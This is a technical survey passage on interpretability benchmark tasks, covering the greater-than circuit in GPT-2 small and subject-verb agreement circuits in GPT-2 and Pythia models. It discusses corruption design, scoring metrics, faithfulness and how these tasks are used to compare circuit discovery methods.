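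Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, avoided the problem by using only words and numbers that are single tokens in all the models studied. This again ruled out years beginning with 19. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters, all reached 99.6% accuracy, but different heads mattered in each model.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) applies the task to Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen-2, Mistral and OLMo, with a score that sums over two-digit endings. A model that splits numbers into digits has no two-digit tokens to sum over, so greater-than scores from different model families may not measure the same thing.

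### A corrupted prompt with more correct answers

Hanna, Liu and Variengien corrupt a prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. This always makes the year earlier, because the last two digits of the original start year are at least 02.

The correct endings for 1701 run from 02 to 99 and include every correct ending for 1741, so a model could give the same correct answer to both prompts. Changing 1741 to 1701 only removes the lower bound, whereas swapping the names in an indirect object prompt makes the right answer wrong.

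Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measured a probability difference of −0.46 on corrupted prompts, compared with 0.81 on clean ones. The corrupted score is below 0 because GPT-2 assigns more probability to endings soon after the start year. If it divided its probability equally among the 98 correct endings for 1701, the probability difference scored against an original start year of 41 would be (58 − 40)/98, or about 0.18, because 58 of those endings are above 41 and 40 are not. Averaged over all original start years from 02 to 98, it would be 0.

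The corruption should therefore be weak for early start years. If the original year is 1705, a model that reads 1701 and favours the next 15 years will still give mostly correct answers. If the original year is 1790, nearly all of them will be wrong. So patching results averaged over start years probably depend more on the later years.

The noun is the same in both prompts, so patching between them cannot show whether GPT-2 predicts later end years for a dynasty than for a siege.

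### Probability difference and cutoff sharpness

The probability difference only compares the total probability of the correct endings with that of the wrong ones. A model that ignored the start year and always predicted 99 would therefore score a perfect 1 on every prompt, because no start year in the dataset ends in 99.

Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure:

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

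For 1741, this is the probability of 42 minus the probability of 40. It is high only if the model's probability rises sharply at the start year. The table gives both measures for some imaginary models.

| Prediction after 1741 | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Always 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 41 | −1 | 0 |
| All 100 endings equally | 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 | 0 |
| 42 to 99 equally | 1 | 1/58 ≈ 0.017 |
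| 42 to 61 equally | 1 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

A high cutoff sharpness is evidence that the model uses the start year, but a model with a low one can still answer correctly. The model in the fourth row makes no mistakes and scores below 0.02. The corrupted prompts provide another check on whether a model uses the start year, since a model that always predicted 99 would get the same probability difference on clean and corrupted prompts.

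GPT-2 small has a mean probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3 percentage points) and a mean cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2 percentage points). Its probabilities jump just above the start year, stay high for 15 to 20 years and then fall. A model that spread all its probability evenly over the next 15 to 20 years would have a cutoff sharpness between 5% and 6.7%, so the 6.0% fits this pattern. Hanna and colleagues think the fall reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages typically last in the training data.

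The most probable token was correct on every prompt, so there are no outright errors to study. Of the five most probable tokens, 98.6% were correct. The model also does well when the final "17" is missing and it has to supply the century itself, with 89% of its probability on valid continuations, counting only its 100 most probable tokens.

### From the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the logits. They first patched the direct path from each head and MLP to the logits, using values from the 01 prompt. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

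The MLP blocks at the final "17" can use the start year only if attention heads have brought it there. To find these heads, the researchers patched the paths that pass through each MLP block. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLP blocks before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1, while MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The main circuit therefore has seven heads and four MLP blocks.

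The paper's head labels are inconsistent. The text lists 7.10 and 8.11, but the captions for the attention patterns and the heads' outputs list 7.11 and 8.10. The captions probably swap the head numbers, because later figures use 7.10 and an appendix describes 7.11 as an extra head outside the circuit. The list in the text is therefore the better one to use when treating the circuit as an answer key.

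The researchers used the logit lens to see what the components contribute. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits, showing which tokens the output would favour. From the last position, the heads attend to the YY token, and their output favours YY more than any other token in the vocabulary. When the year in the prompt is 1741, for example, they favour "41", which is a wrong answer. The MLP blocks turn this information into a preference for later years.

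The next table combines the logit lens results with those of another patching test. Hanna and colleagues separately patched each block's direct route to the logits and its routes through later MLP blocks, and measured how much performance dropped.

| Block | Endings its output favours | Drop, direct route | Drop, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | No greater-than pattern | 14% | 39% |
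| MLP 9 | Those above YY | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Those above YY | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Roughly the 50 years after YY | Not reported | No such route |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for later blocks, while MLPs 9 to 11 make later years more likely in the output. The comparison takes several steps, since MLP 9 affects the output about as much through later blocks as it does directly.

### Inside the MLP blocks

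MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and replacing any one neuron's activation with its value from the 01 prompt usually has almost no effect. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because each one has a fixed pattern of logits that it raises or lowers, and the input only determines how strongly. But the correct pattern changes with the start year. When the start year changes from 41 to 42, the boundary has to move from 41 to 42 as well.

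A sum of many neurons can produce a boundary that moves with the start year. One of the important neurons always favours later years, while another lowers the logits of all years when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century. Together, the ten most important neurons produce an imperfect greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

Hanna and colleagues also looked for an internal number line. They applied principal component analysis to the inputs of the MLP blocks to find the directions in which these vectors vary most. Plotted along the first two directions, the inputs lie in order of start year. The model's embeddings of the year tokens already show much of this order, although the years 02 to 09 form a separate cluster.

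They could not show that the model relies on this order. Removing the directions they had found made little difference. Erasing all the information about the start year that a linear function could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the MLP blocks may use the start year in some other form.

### Testing the circuit

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Hanna and colleagues gave the original prompt only to the routes in the circuit and the 01 prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's score (89.0% if calculated from the rounded figures). The cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%. When they swapped the two prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

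The sufficiency test leaves everything before the seven heads intact. In an extended version of the circuit, MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 process the start year at its own position, and the seven heads then use the result. This version scored 71.5%, even though the researchers corrupted more of the model. They did not trace how the heads' queries are computed, and they left the inputs to those queries uncorrupted.

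They also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits that broke the chain from the start year through the heads and MLP blocks to the logits scored poorly. If at least one complete chain survived, each additional component shared with the original circuit improved the score, and MLP blocks improved it most.

The 89.5% is a plain ratio of two scores and does not subtract a corrupted baseline. Haklay and colleagues also use a plain ratio. Its zero point is a probability difference of 0, but a fully corrupted model scores about −0.46 and would get −56%. With the baselines from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, the normalised faithfulness of the circuit is

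(0.727 + 0.46) / (0.81 + 0.46) ≈ 0.93

By the same formula, the −36.6% in the reverse test becomes about 0.07, so the model without the circuit does barely better than a fully corrupted model. These two values are approximate because the baselines come from a different random set of prompts. They are still good evidence that the circuit carries most of the information about the start year, and later researchers have tested whether automated methods can recover the circuit.

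### Prices, number sequences and reversed dates

Hanna, Liu and Variengien tested the circuit on other prompts to see whether it was specific to the original sentence. In the table, recovery is how much of the model's performance remained when they ablated everything outside the original circuit.

| Prompt | Appropriate endings | What GPT-2 small predicts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NOUN started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 98.8% |
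| The price of that ITEM ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 67.8% |
| The NOUN ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| The NOUN lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |

For the number sequence, the model uses the whole original circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads, 7.11 and 6.1. Adding these raised recovery to 90.3%.

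The price and sequence prompts later became separate test tasks. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used automated methods to find new circuits for them. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The greater-than circuits overlapped by at least 60% in components and about 40% in edges, while circuits for unrelated tasks often overlapped by only 5% to 15% in edges. Each greater-than circuit also worked well on the other greater-than tasks.

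In the last two rows of the table, the same mechanism produces wrong answers. GPT-2 small evidently does not infer from "ended" and "started", or from "BC", that the second number should be smaller. Patching the circuit's components improved the answers to these prompts.

Something similar happens with sequences of random years, where no ending is more appropriate than another. After a short sequence, GPT-2 mostly predicts a number above the last one. This tendency weakens as the sequence gets longer and disappears at about 20 numbers. The greater-than circuit is responsible here too, so GPT-2 seems to use it by default when the prompt contains a few years in a row.

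On some other prompts where the circuit would help, GPT-2 instead relies on entirely different heads and MLP blocks. After "17YY is smaller than 17", it always repeats YY. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where 05 would continue the pattern, it often adds one instead of two. After a falling sequence, it spreads its predictions about equally above and below the last number.

### Between memorisation and generalisation

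Hanna and colleagues considered whether GPT-2 has learned something general about numbers or has only memorised which endings follow which. The circuit is compatible with a lookup table, in which the attention heads pass "41" to the MLP blocks and these raise the probability of a stored list of later years. The price prompts do not rule this out, because they use the same two-digit tokens as the years and a stored order of those tokens would work for both.

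The ordered number vectors suggest some more general knowledge of numbers, but the ablations did not show that GPT-2 uses this order. Its failures on "smaller than" and on simple arithmetic sequences are also evidence against a general numerical ability. However, GPT-2 detects from varied contexts that a larger number should follow, finds the number to compare with and applies the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues conclude that this is more than exact memorisation but less than general mathematical ability.

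### The replication with cross-layer transcoders

Later researchers re-examined the circuit, looking for units smaller than MLP blocks. A transcoder is a replacement for an MLP block, trained to produce the same output from the same input using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) included a detailed analysis of greater-than in GPT-2 small. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced a cross-layer version in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of its features reads the input to one MLP block and contributes to the output of that block and all later ones.

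In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether this method would recover the known mechanism. Its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text. They selected the features that contributed most to the ten most probable endings of one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and recorded which endings each feature favoured.

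The method recovered the broad route from the start year to the last position, and it found features that promote larger numbers. One of these is active before large values in prices, percentages and measurements as well as dates, which fits the earlier finding that price prompts use the same circuit. The researchers did not need the long series of patching experiments used to find the original circuit.

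However, the features differ from the MLP neurons in the original study. Some hardly depend on the start year. One of the most influential makes endings above 60 more likely whatever the start year, so it would raise the probability of 62 even after 1790. Others are very narrow. One affects the endings only when the start year is between 06 and 14, and another only when it is 11. Another feature makes even endings more likely after odd start years, and one works against the task by making small numbers more likely.

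Goodfire suggests selecting features over many prompts might remove some of the irrelevant ones and give a result closer to the original circuit. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features are probably a result of the method. Its training rewards using few features at a time, which favours special cases over a single smooth pattern. They give addition as another example, where transcoders produce separate features for different combinations of inputs, although other research has found an ordered, helix-like representation of numbers in language models.

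Cross-layer transcoders may also misrepresent the order of the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. This matters for greater-than because MLP 8 works mainly through later MLP blocks, and a transcoder feature that writes directly to all later layers could hide that dependence. The narrow features Goodfire found, which look like entries in a lookup table, are weak evidence that GPT-2 has memorised the answers, because the method tends to produce such features anyway.

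## Subject-verb agreement

Researchers devised indirect object identification and greater-than to study circuits, but subject-verb agreement has a longer history. Linguists cite it as evidence that people represent sentences as nested phrases and not just as strings of words. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned it into a test of whether a neural network with no built-in grammar could learn a rule that depends on sentence structure.

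### Why intervening words matter

In the present tense, an English verb takes one form after a singular subject ("the key is") and another after a plural one ("the keys are"). When the verb directly follows its subject, a model only has to use the last word. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", however, the last noun before the verb is "cabinet", so a model that matches the verb to the most recent noun will predict "is". A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. People occasionally make agreement errors because of attractors too. Any number of words can separate the subject from its verb, so a model that looks back a fixed distance will also fail on some sentences. To be right every time, a model has to identify which noun is the subject.

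Linzen and colleagues cut off about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences just before a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of the test sentences. But a version given only the common nouns was wrong on just 4.2%, so most ordinary sentences hardly test grammar.

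The sentences with attractors are more informative. When the last noun before the verb had the same number as the subject, the error rate was 0.7% for singular subjects and 1.4% for plural ones. When that noun was an attractor, the rates were 6.5% and 5.4%, and with four attractors the error rate was 17.6%. Relative clauses, which modify a noun as in "the landmarks that this article lists", also made the task harder. With one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause, and 25% when the clause had no introductory word such as "that".

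Those results come from networks trained specifically to predict number. When Linzen and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google chose the wrong verb form 28.5% of the time when the sentence had a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone is not enough for a network to learn agreement. Transformers have since overturned that conclusion. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, makes few such errors on similar sentences, as shown below.

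Linzen and colleagues also looked for the mechanism and found that one of the network's 50 units tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural through a phrase such as "of the boys". At the word "that", the unit reset and began to track the subject of the new clause. In a longer sentence, it gradually stopped encoding that the words were inside a clause, and the network chose the wrong verb form.

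### A corruption that reverses the answer

Sentences from Wikipedia differ in many ways, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated their test sentences from templates, each with a particular structure. The model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a minimal pair, in which only the verb form differs. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) points out that some of these test sentences differ only in the words after the verb. A model that processes text from left to right gets the same prompt for two such sentences, so including both counts the same test twice.

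Circuit researchers need a pair of prompts that differ before the verb. Hanna and colleagues use "The keys on the cabinet" as the clean prompt and "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted one. This change affects the answers differently from the corruptions they use for the other two tasks. The scores are for GPT-2 small, measured as logit difference for indirect object identification and as probability difference for greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

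| Task | What the corruption changes | Clean score | Corrupted score | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | A third name replaces S2 | 3.80 | 0.03 | Neither original name is clearly right |
| Greater-than | The start year ends in 01 | 0.81 | −0.46 | Right endings stay right, and others become right |
| Subject-verb agreement | The subject changes number | 0.16 | −0.16 | Right and wrong verbs trade places |

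A circuit that scores singular and plural verbs equally therefore gets a normalised faithfulness of 0.5, not 0. The same is true for indirect object prompts whose corruption reverses the answer.

Changing the subject's number also changes whether the prompt has an attractor. "Cabinet" is an attractor for "keys" but not for "key", so corrupting "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet" makes the prompt easier, and the reverse change makes it harder. A set of pairs should therefore contain both changes in equal numbers, or the patching results will mix the effect of the subject's number with the effect of removing an attractor.

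### Which verbs count

"The keys on the cabinet" has many correct continuations, and researchers disagree about how to score them. Linzen and colleagues compared the singular and plural forms of the verb that followed in the original sentence, and template tests do the same with a few hand-picked verbs. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) object that such tests don't measure whether a model can inflect any given verb, or whether it will produce a correct verb when it writes freely. They propose scoring the two separately.

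They illustrate the problem with an imaginary language that has only two verbs, "be" and "exist". The model prefers "are" to "is" but "exists" to "exist". Probabilities of 0.6 for "are", 0.1 for "is", 0.1 for "exist" and 0.2 for "exists" fit their example. The last row adds the score that Hanna and colleagues use.

| Scoring rule | Calculation after "The keys to the cabinet" | Score |
|---|---|---|
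| One verb pair | "are" beats "is" | 1.0 |
| All verb pairs, equally weighted | One right, one wrong | 0.5 |
| Correct share of the verb probability | (0.6 + 0.1) / 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Probability difference | 0.7 − 0.3 | 0.4 |

In a real model, most of the probability after "The keys on the cabinet" may go to words other than present-tense verbs, such as "door". If the verbs in the example had a total probability of only 0.2, the correct share would still be 0.7, but the probability difference would fall to 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08. This helps explain why GPT-2 small's clean score is only 0.16. A model that puts 90% of its verb probability on correct forms scores 0.16 if the listed verbs have a total probability of 0.2.

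The probability difference can rise because the model assigns more probability to verbs overall, even if it is no better at choosing between singular and plural. Patching between matched prompts limits this problem because both prompts lead up to a verb.

Newman and colleagues give a real case in which the rules disagree. They tested BERT, a model that fills in a missing word, on "The senators that the skater [blank] are young". The template test uses the verbs "like", "hate" and "love". BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes" but got the other two verbs right, for a score of 0.67. But it gave other verbs much higher probabilities in this sentence. "Meets" had a probability of 0.20 and "meet" 0.048, and BERT also ranked the correct forms of "encounter", "see" and "face" above the incorrect ones.

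To score models across all verbs, Newman and colleagues compiled a list of 3,562 verbs, of which 1,265 have both their singular and plural forms as single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Models are worse at inflecting verbs to which they assign low probability. Tests with a few common verbs give higher scores than tests with many verbs on several structures, including agreement inside and across object relative clauses.

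Another way to make scoring stricter is to require the model to get both prompts in a pair right. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) count a pair as correct only if the model prefers "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Early in training, their models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. Such a model gets half the individual prompts right on a balanced set, but none of these models reached 2% when scored by pairs. Scoring by pairs is a better test of whether a model uses the subject's number, since a model that always prefers the same verb form scores zero.

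### Simple sentences, phrases and clauses

The difficulty of a prompt depends on what comes between the subject and the verb. The table gives Newman and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL on some of the template structures.

| Structure | Example | One verb pair | All pairs equally | Correct share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
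| Across a subject relative clause | The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Simple sentences are the easiest under the single-pair rule. Measured by the correct share of probability, however, GPT-2 XL does better across an object relative clause than in a simple sentence. Newman and colleagues suggest that this is because some verb forms are also nouns. "The officer" can continue with "experiences joy", but also with "experience is overwhelming", and the score counts the noun "experience" as a wrong verb. Some of the apparent errors on simple sentences are therefore not errors. Linzen and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2016, when they considered adding up the probabilities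 of all verbs and decided against it.

In the last structure, the verb directly follows its subject, "lawyers", and the other noun, "friend", comes earlier. "Friend" is not an attractor in the strict sense, but it can still mislead a model.

### Two patterns in GPT-2's neurons

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, moved from testing whether models get agreement right to asking which parts of them produce it. They used six structures with 300 prompts each and swapped the subject's number in every prompt. For each version of a prompt, let R be the probability of the correct verb form divided by that of the wrong form. Their measure of the swap's total effect is then equivalent to

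total effect = R(singular subject) × R(plural subject) − 1

If the correct verb form is 40 times as probable as the incorrect one in both versions of the sentence, the total effect is 40 × 40 − 1 = 1,599. If the model favours the singular form by a factor of 40 regardless of the subject, the total effect is 40 × 1/40 − 1 = 0. The total effect therefore measures sensitivity to the subject, but a high value does not show that the model is right in both cases. For example, if the correct form is 4,000 times as probable as the incorrect one after the singular subject but only half as probable after the plural subject, the total effect is 1,999, although the model picks the wrong verb after the plural subject.

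When the subject stood next to the verb, the total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the GPT-2 model. Putting one or two adverbs between them, as in "The kids gently admire", increased the effect. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that this is because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses decreased the effect. Two adverbs add as many tokens as a prepositional phrase, so the kind of words between subject and verb matters more than how many there are. In GPT-2 Medium, R was higher for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, and for a given subject it was higher when the other noun matched it in number.

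To find the neurons responsible, Finlayson and colleagues used activation patching, replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its value from the prompt that had the other subject. They then selected the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest effects. When the verb directly followed the subject, these effects grew towards the last layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero.

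Finlayson and colleagues read this as evidence of two mechanisms. Part of the difference may arise because, when the subject is the last word of the prompt, its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. If the subject comes earlier, an attention head has to carry its number there. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, had the same two patterns, whereas XLNet, which learns from words in many different orders, had only one.

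Finlayson and colleagues found that structures linguists would call similar shared more of their important neurons. For each model, however, they present the layer that best fits the linguistic comparison, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. They got no consistent results for attention heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models (2026)* notes that causal studies still leave largely open how far different constructions share attention heads.

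### No agreed answer key

The study identified important neurons but not a circuit that later researchers could use as a reference, and there is still no agreed reference circuit for subject-verb agreement. Studies examine different models, use different sentences and look for different units, so their results are hard to combine into one list of components. Even within a single model, a circuit for simple sentences may not work for sentences with relative clauses.

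Researchers therefore cannot score a discovery method on this task by checking whether it recovers a known list of heads. Hanna and colleagues instead judge the circuits by faithfulness, which is enough to show that edge attribution patching, a fast approximate method discussed in the next section, produces circuits that fail completely on this task until they are very large.

### Feature circuits in Pythia-70M

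Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for agreement circuits made of sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. They used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and adapted Finlayson and colleagues' data to test agreement in simple sentences, within a relative clause, across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase. They estimated how much each feature affects the choice between the two verb forms and kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold.

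A sparse autoencoder does not reproduce the model's activations perfectly, so the circuits also contain error nodes, which hold whatever the features miss. Averaged over the structures, fewer than 100 nodes, including error nodes, accounted for most of the model's performance. A circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favors the feature circuits, because a single error node can hold a lot of information. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits.

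Human raters found the features easier to understand than the neurons, giving features from the relative-clause circuit an average interpretability score of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have judged differently.

Marks and colleagues labelled every feature in a small circuit of 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause and found two pathways. Both begin with features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. In one pathway, these features promote matching verb forms wherever the verb may come. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase, where the model predicts the verb.

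This circuit and the one for prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features, including many that detect both kinds of phrase. Pythia-70M therefore seems to treat "that the managers like" and "near the cars" in much the same way, although they are grammatically quite different. The circuits for simple sentences and for agreement inside a relative clause overlap less with these two. That fits the division Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2.

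The account of the two pathways is easy to follow, but the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, and most of what the model does on these sentences lies outside the circuit. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early features often respond to particular words and may not carry over to new sentences.

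The 0.21 can't be compared with Hanna and colleagues' scores either, because Marks and colleagues use mean ablation. Their zero point is a model that has information about the type of sentence but not the subject. If that model has no preference between the verb forms, a circuit with 21% of the full preference scores 0.21. If the zero point were instead the model's output on a corrupted prompt that reverses the preference, the same circuit would score about 0.6.

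### How the circuit changes during training

Yao and colleagues studied models from the same Pythia family, whose developers saved copies of each model throughout training. They tracked agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in random seed. Their prompts have a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". They used 400 pairs to find components and 192 others to test them.

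Their basic score is the agreement gap G. For a clean and a corrupted prompt, it is the average of

G = log [ p(verb that fits the clean prompt) / p(verb that fits the corrupted prompt) ]

A model that gets agreement right has a positive gap on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. At the end of training, Pythia-1B has gaps of 3.48 and −3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Yao and colleagues then define two measures for a component or group of components:

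necessity = (G on clean prompts − G after mean ablation) / (G on clean prompts)

sufficiency = (G on clean prompts − G after patching) / (G on clean prompts − G on corrupted prompts)

Necessity is 100% if ablating the components removes the model's preference entirely. To measure sufficiency, one runs the clean prompt but gives the components their values from the corrupted prompt. Sufficiency is 100% if this patch changes the model's answer as much as changing the subject would. When the gaps on the two prompts are equal and opposite, a sufficiency of 50% means the patch has cancelled the preference without creating one for the other verb.

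Sufficiency is an easier test than faithfulness, because later components outside the circuit can react to the patched values and help pass the change on.

All the models had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that step, the ten smaller models got a median of 96.9% of the pairs right, and Pythia-1B got 99.0%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 91.7% and 94.8%. The remaining errors were in sentences with attractors.

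The table shows that the mechanism in Pythia-1B kept changing long after the behaviour had settled. The second column estimates how many neurons at the subject's position are needed to reach 50% on both measures. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons with RelP, a gradient-based method covered in the next section. The other columns give the lower of the two measures for single attention heads, where 13.7 again means head 7 in layer 13.

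| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Not in the top five |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The circuit shrank quickly and then stayed small, with some fluctuation. The neurons were fairly stable, with 20 of the 21 at step 18,000 still in the set at step 50,000, but the head that carried their information changed. Yao and colleagues patched individual neurons while holding one head fixed, and found that neurons that had first acted through head 15.7 gradually came to act through 13.7.

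The smaller models followed a similar course. They needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000, and by the end of training eight of the ten needed between 6 and 58. The other two had sudden setbacks during training, after which their circuits grew again, and one finished with 255 neurons. The most important head changed in six of the ten models, sometimes to one in an earlier layer and sometimes to one in a later layer. A list of heads for this task therefore applies only to one model at one point in its training, even if the model's accuracy has hardly changed since.

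Yao and colleagues do not know why the circuits shrink. They suggest that a model first uses whatever features happen to help, and a smaller, more specialised circuit then develops from these.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the fully trained Pythia-1B, they built a circuit consisting of head 13.7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, act at the subject. They are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns, so they detect plurals. Head 13.7 carries this information to the last word of the prompt, where three neurons in layers 14 and 15 promote the correct verb forms and five suppress them. Ablating those five increases the agreement gap by about a quarter, much as removing the negative name movers improves indirect object identification.

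Ablating the whole circuit lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Patching it moves the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. For comparison, Yao and colleagues tested head 13.7 together with *all* the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many. That larger set had a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%, so the 18 neurons do nearly as well.

The output of head 13.7 has 256 dimensions, but a single direction in that space has a necessity and sufficiency of about 71%, as much as the whole head. Patching everything in the head's output except this direction has almost no effect on the verb.

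Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as complete. Head 15.2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left out the first MLP block at the subject because ablating it damaged the model's predictions too broadly, but they think the model may first compute the noun's number there. If so, the circuit explains how that information reaches the verb but not where it comes from. They also built the circuit partly by hand, adding neurons that looked important and removing three that turned out to be redundant, so another team might end up with a somewhat different circuit.

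### Does the circuit work on other sentences?

The circuit comes from a single template, so Yao and colleagues tested it on other structures, new words and natural text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Test prompts | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
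| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Simple sentence | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| New subject nouns | The lawyer near the doctors | Not reported | 82% |
| New verbs | The guard near the doctors (runs/run) | Not reported | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | Not reported | 42% |

The good results on relative clauses fit Marks and colleagues' finding that Pythia-70M handles them much like prepositional phrases. Simple sentences again differ somewhat. When Yao and colleagues patched the circuit's values from the original template into simple sentences, sufficiency was 85%, but it was only 59% in the other direction. So the model does not represent number in quite the same way when the verb directly follows the subject.

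The WikiText test used 80 sentences, half with singular and half with plural subjects. Yao and colleagues wrote the counterpart of each one by hand and changed past-tense verbs to the present. The vocabulary is far more varied than in the template, with subjects such as "the symptoms of AML" and "the door of the central shrine". But nearly all the sentences have a prepositional phrase after the subject, like the prompts used to find the circuit. The test is good evidence that the circuit works with natural wording, but weaker evidence that it works with other sentence structures.

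The circuit fails when an adverb such as "often" comes right before the verb. The model still predicts the correct verb form in these sentences, and its agreement gap is even slightly larger than on the original prompts, but patching the circuit no longer reverses the prediction. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the last position work only directly after a noun phrase. The last word need not be a noun, since the circuit works after "The guard that the doctor liked", but every prompt where it works ends with the complete subject phrase. After an adverb, the model presumably uses other neurons to turn the subject's number into a verb form, and nobody has identified them yet.

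## How the tasks are used to compare discovery methods

Researchers compare circuit discovery methods by running them on the same tasks. They can check the circuits found for indirect object identification and greater-than against a reference circuit, but for subject-verb agreement they can only test how well the circuit works.

| | Indirect object identification | Greater-than | Subject-verb agreement |
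|---|---|---|---|
| What the corruption changes | One or more names | The last two digits of the start year, to 01 | The number of the subject |
| Correct answers | 1 | 1 to 97, depending on the start year | Every listed verb in the right form |
| Usual score | Logit difference | Probability difference | Probability difference, or a comparison of two verb forms |
| Reference circuit | 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small | 7 attention heads and 4 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small | None agreed |
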